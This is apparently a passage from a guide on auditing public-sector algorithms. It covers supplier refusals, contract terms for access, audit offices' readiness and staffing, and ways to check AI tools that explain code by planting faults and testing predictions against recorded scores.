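Before recording a refusal, the auditor should make it harder to refuse. She can offer to read the material at the supplier's office under a confidentiality agreement. She can also ask for less than the formula, such as a list of the facts that the program uses and the results of the supplier's own tests. If the law lets her demand documents from suppliers, she cites the provision and sets a date. She keeps every reply, and then writes something like this:

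> On 27 March the supplier refused to show us how its program calculates the score because it regards the method as a trade secret. The contract gives the city no right to see the method either. We therefore express no opinion on whether the scores are correct. The city withheld €1.28 million because of these scores and has no evidence that they are correct.

She criticizes the city, which signed the contract. She doesn't call the scores wrong, and she doesn't guess why the supplier refused, because a company with a flawless program might refuse too.

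The refusal hardly matters in this case because the main finding doesn't depend on how the program works. If the by-law had allowed the city to withhold grants on the score alone, the auditor would have had to know whether the scores were right. She would then describe the refusal at the front of her report and qualify or disclaim her opinion, depending on how much of the audit the refusal blocked.

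### Powers and contract terms

An auditor needs a legal right to see the agency's records, including messages and working files, and to question the officials involved. To compare groups, she also needs a lawful way to use personal data or have a statistics office do so for her. In the city's case, her powers covered the city but not its supplier. If the legislature hasn't extended an auditor's powers to suppliers, only the contract can do so.

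| Contract term | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The supplier records the inputs, version and output for each case, and the agency can export them | Recalculate a score or reconstruct a decision |
| The supplier announces updates and keeps old versions until the time for appeals and audits has passed | Rerun a past decision |
| The agency and its auditors may run test cases on a copy of the live system | Enter invented cases or change one fact |
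| The supplier states in writing what the score predicts, which facts it uses and how it tested the program | Compare the question with the legal test, or test the controls |
| Auditors may inspect the formula or model in confidence | Find the cause of a fault |
| The same duties bind the supplier's own suppliers | Any of the above, when the supplier rents its model from another firm |

The contract should also let the agency leave without penalty if the supplier breaks these terms, or they will be worth little.

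Brand and colleagues list documentation, access to both sides' data and monitoring after launch among the issues public bodies face when they buy AI. They found no common international guidelines for this, though the European Commission had published draft standard clauses. EUROSAI recommends that governments enforce suppliers' duties on maintenance, updates, monitoring and documentation.

In the European Court of Auditors' magazine, ECA Journal (2026), three Dutch auditors describe an algorithm that an outside partner built to help a department's road inspectors. The department then had no way to monitor how well it worked, and the inspectors hardly used it because they felt they already knew what to do.

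Agencies can also acquire AI without setting out to buy it. NAO's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for the audit committees of British public bodies, warns that suppliers now routinely build AI into ordinary software as a background function, and that users don't always notice. Contract terms should therefore cover updates that add AI to software the agency already has.

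### How ready audit offices are

Few audit offices have many people who could do the work in the table's specialist rows. In the March 2026 parallel audit by twelve EUROSAI offices of their governments' use of AI, all nine countries that answered the question on skills reported a shortage of AI experts in industry, and 78 per cent reported a shortage of researchers. These figures describe national labour markets, not the audit offices' own staff, but the offices have to recruit from those markets.

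The audit also found that governments were adopting AI faster than they could prove its effects. While 78 per cent reported productivity gains, only 44 per cent had a way to assess the results of their AI projects, so some seem to have reported gains they had no system for measuring. Of the six governments that named their indicators, five measured things like time saved and workload. Two measured accuracy, so an auditor who asks an agency for its error rate may well be the first to do so.

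Heyaca and Pallotta's OECD working paper, *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, draws on consultations with 15 audit institutions about how they use AI. They found that this use was at an early stage, with limited in-house technical expertise and a gap between pilots and daily use. Genaro-Moya and colleagues argue that audit offices must adapt their staff and technology, but they call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on published reports rather than tests of what auditors can do.

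Australia's federal auditors have been catching up on AI for several years. Their audit of the government's accounts for 2022–23 found that 36 bodies had adopted AI or similar technology, most of them without policies to govern it, according to parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit. Brookes reported in *'We need to learn how those machines work'* that the audit office would not use generative AI before a thorough risk assessment. It has since adopted Microsoft Copilot across the office.

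In August the UK's National Audit Office (2026) published a timetable for learning to audit AI. It expects to complete a small number of case studies in 2026–27 and to make AI audits routine between 2030 and 2035. The office is one of the better-prepared, and many agencies won't wait that long to use AI.

### Staff, partners and consultants

An audit office that employs its own data scientists can use them in every audit, and they learn what counts as evidence. The European Court of Auditors has a team of ten for data analysis, IT audits, AI and automation. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Looking to Modernize Audits, Databases with AI*, GAO's Innovation Lab employs technologists, data scientists and people who have developed AI models elsewhere. AlWuhaib adds that GAO builds AI tools for its own use partly to learn their limits, which helps it judge other agencies' systems.

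People with technical training are hard to recruit. According to a figure cited by Genaro-Moya and colleagues, less than 1 per cent of AI graduates in the United States choose government jobs. Hiring one data scientist is also not enough. The Dutch auditors concluded from their own work that an algorithm audit needs a mixed team with knowledge of governance, data, models, privacy rules and IT.

Small audit offices could share a team that inspects algorithms. They already share guidance and tools. Brazil's federal audit court developed ChatTCU, an assistant that finds case information and summarises findings, and institutions across Latin America are adapting it, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*. A university institute built an assistant for procurement audits for the Bulgarian National Audit Office. These tools help auditors with their own paperwork, but a shared team that inspects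 other bodies' algorithms would need legal access in every place it works. That seems feasible for city auditors in one country.

Hiring an expert makes sense for rare, difficult systems. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that Cyprus's auditor-general prefers to keep expertise in the office but hires specialists for the IT systems of the national health scheme and the planning service. Consultancy accounts for 7.5 per cent of the office's proposed 2027 budget of €12.06 million, or about €0.9 million. The auditor should ask whether the expert's firm sells AI to the government. She should also give the expert a narrow question, such as "Why do these three applications now get different scores?", which can produce an answer that she can check, rather than "Is this system fair?", which will produce a long report.

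### AI tools that read code for the auditor

An auditor can also ask an AI system to explain a program in plain words or rebuild its formula in a spreadsheet. The National Audit Office's guide lists translating obsolete code among the uses of AI that it has seen in government or that public bodies are considering, and a tool that can translate a program can usually explain it too.

Audit offices mostly use AI for tasks other than reading another agency's code. GAO listed ten uses as of March 2026, including searching audit findings, sorting public comments and summarising laws that require it to do an audit, and none involves reading another agency's code. The European Court of Auditors uses AI to sort thousands of projects into categories and to compare drafts of legislation. The National Audit Office of Lithuania has a tool that checks one institution's data in 15 minutes instead of four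 to eight hours, according to its *Robotic auditing already in Lithuania*.

The audit offices' rules for AI tools would also suit using those tools to read code. GAO requires that AI-generated content be reviewed by a person and backed by verifiable sources. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) requires auditors to document any use of AI in the audit plan and to test, validate and review the results. The European auditors keep the prompts and outputs as audit evidence.

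A reviewer who can't read code has to test an explanation of it against things she can see, because she can't tell whether the explanation is accurate just by reading it.

Suppose the city replaces the supplier's program with a formula that its own staff wrote, and gives the auditor the code. She first works out the scores for five applications by hand from the written formula, then checks that the tool's spreadsheet gives the same results. If the spreadsheet gets any of them wrong, she can't use it yet.

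Next, she asks a programmer outside the audited department to make six copies of the code and put one fault into each of three, such as a wrong weight or two swapped formulas. She gives all six to the tool without saying how many are faulty. If the tool finds the three faults and reports none in the other copies, she can place some trust in it. If it reports faults in all six, it is no help. The programmer should also delete the comments, which are notes that programmers write for each other and the computer ignores. A comment may wrongly label the formula for owners "formula for tenants", and the tool might repeat that mistake.

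The most useful check is to turn the tool's explanation into predictions about scores that the city has already recorded. Suppose the explanation is that the code ignores income from a second job. Then an applicant with two jobs should have the score that the formula gives for the first job alone. The auditor works out that score for 20 such applicants and compares it with the recorded one. If all 20 match, and including the second job would have given different scores, she has strong evidence of the fault without relying on the tool. She can put the 20 cases in her report and keep the tool's explanation in the working papers.

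If the tool's answer is that the code contains no fault, the supervisor has nothing to look up, so she has to recalculate a random sample of recorded scores, as she would without the tool.

The supervisor should also use a tool that her office has approved for confidential material, because the code may contain security details and the test cases contain personal data. The Australian National Audit Office, for example, limits its staff's use of public chatbots.

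If the auditor's predictions still don't match the record after a second attempt, she needs someone who can read code. Giving that person the cases that didn't match should make the job shorter and cheaper.
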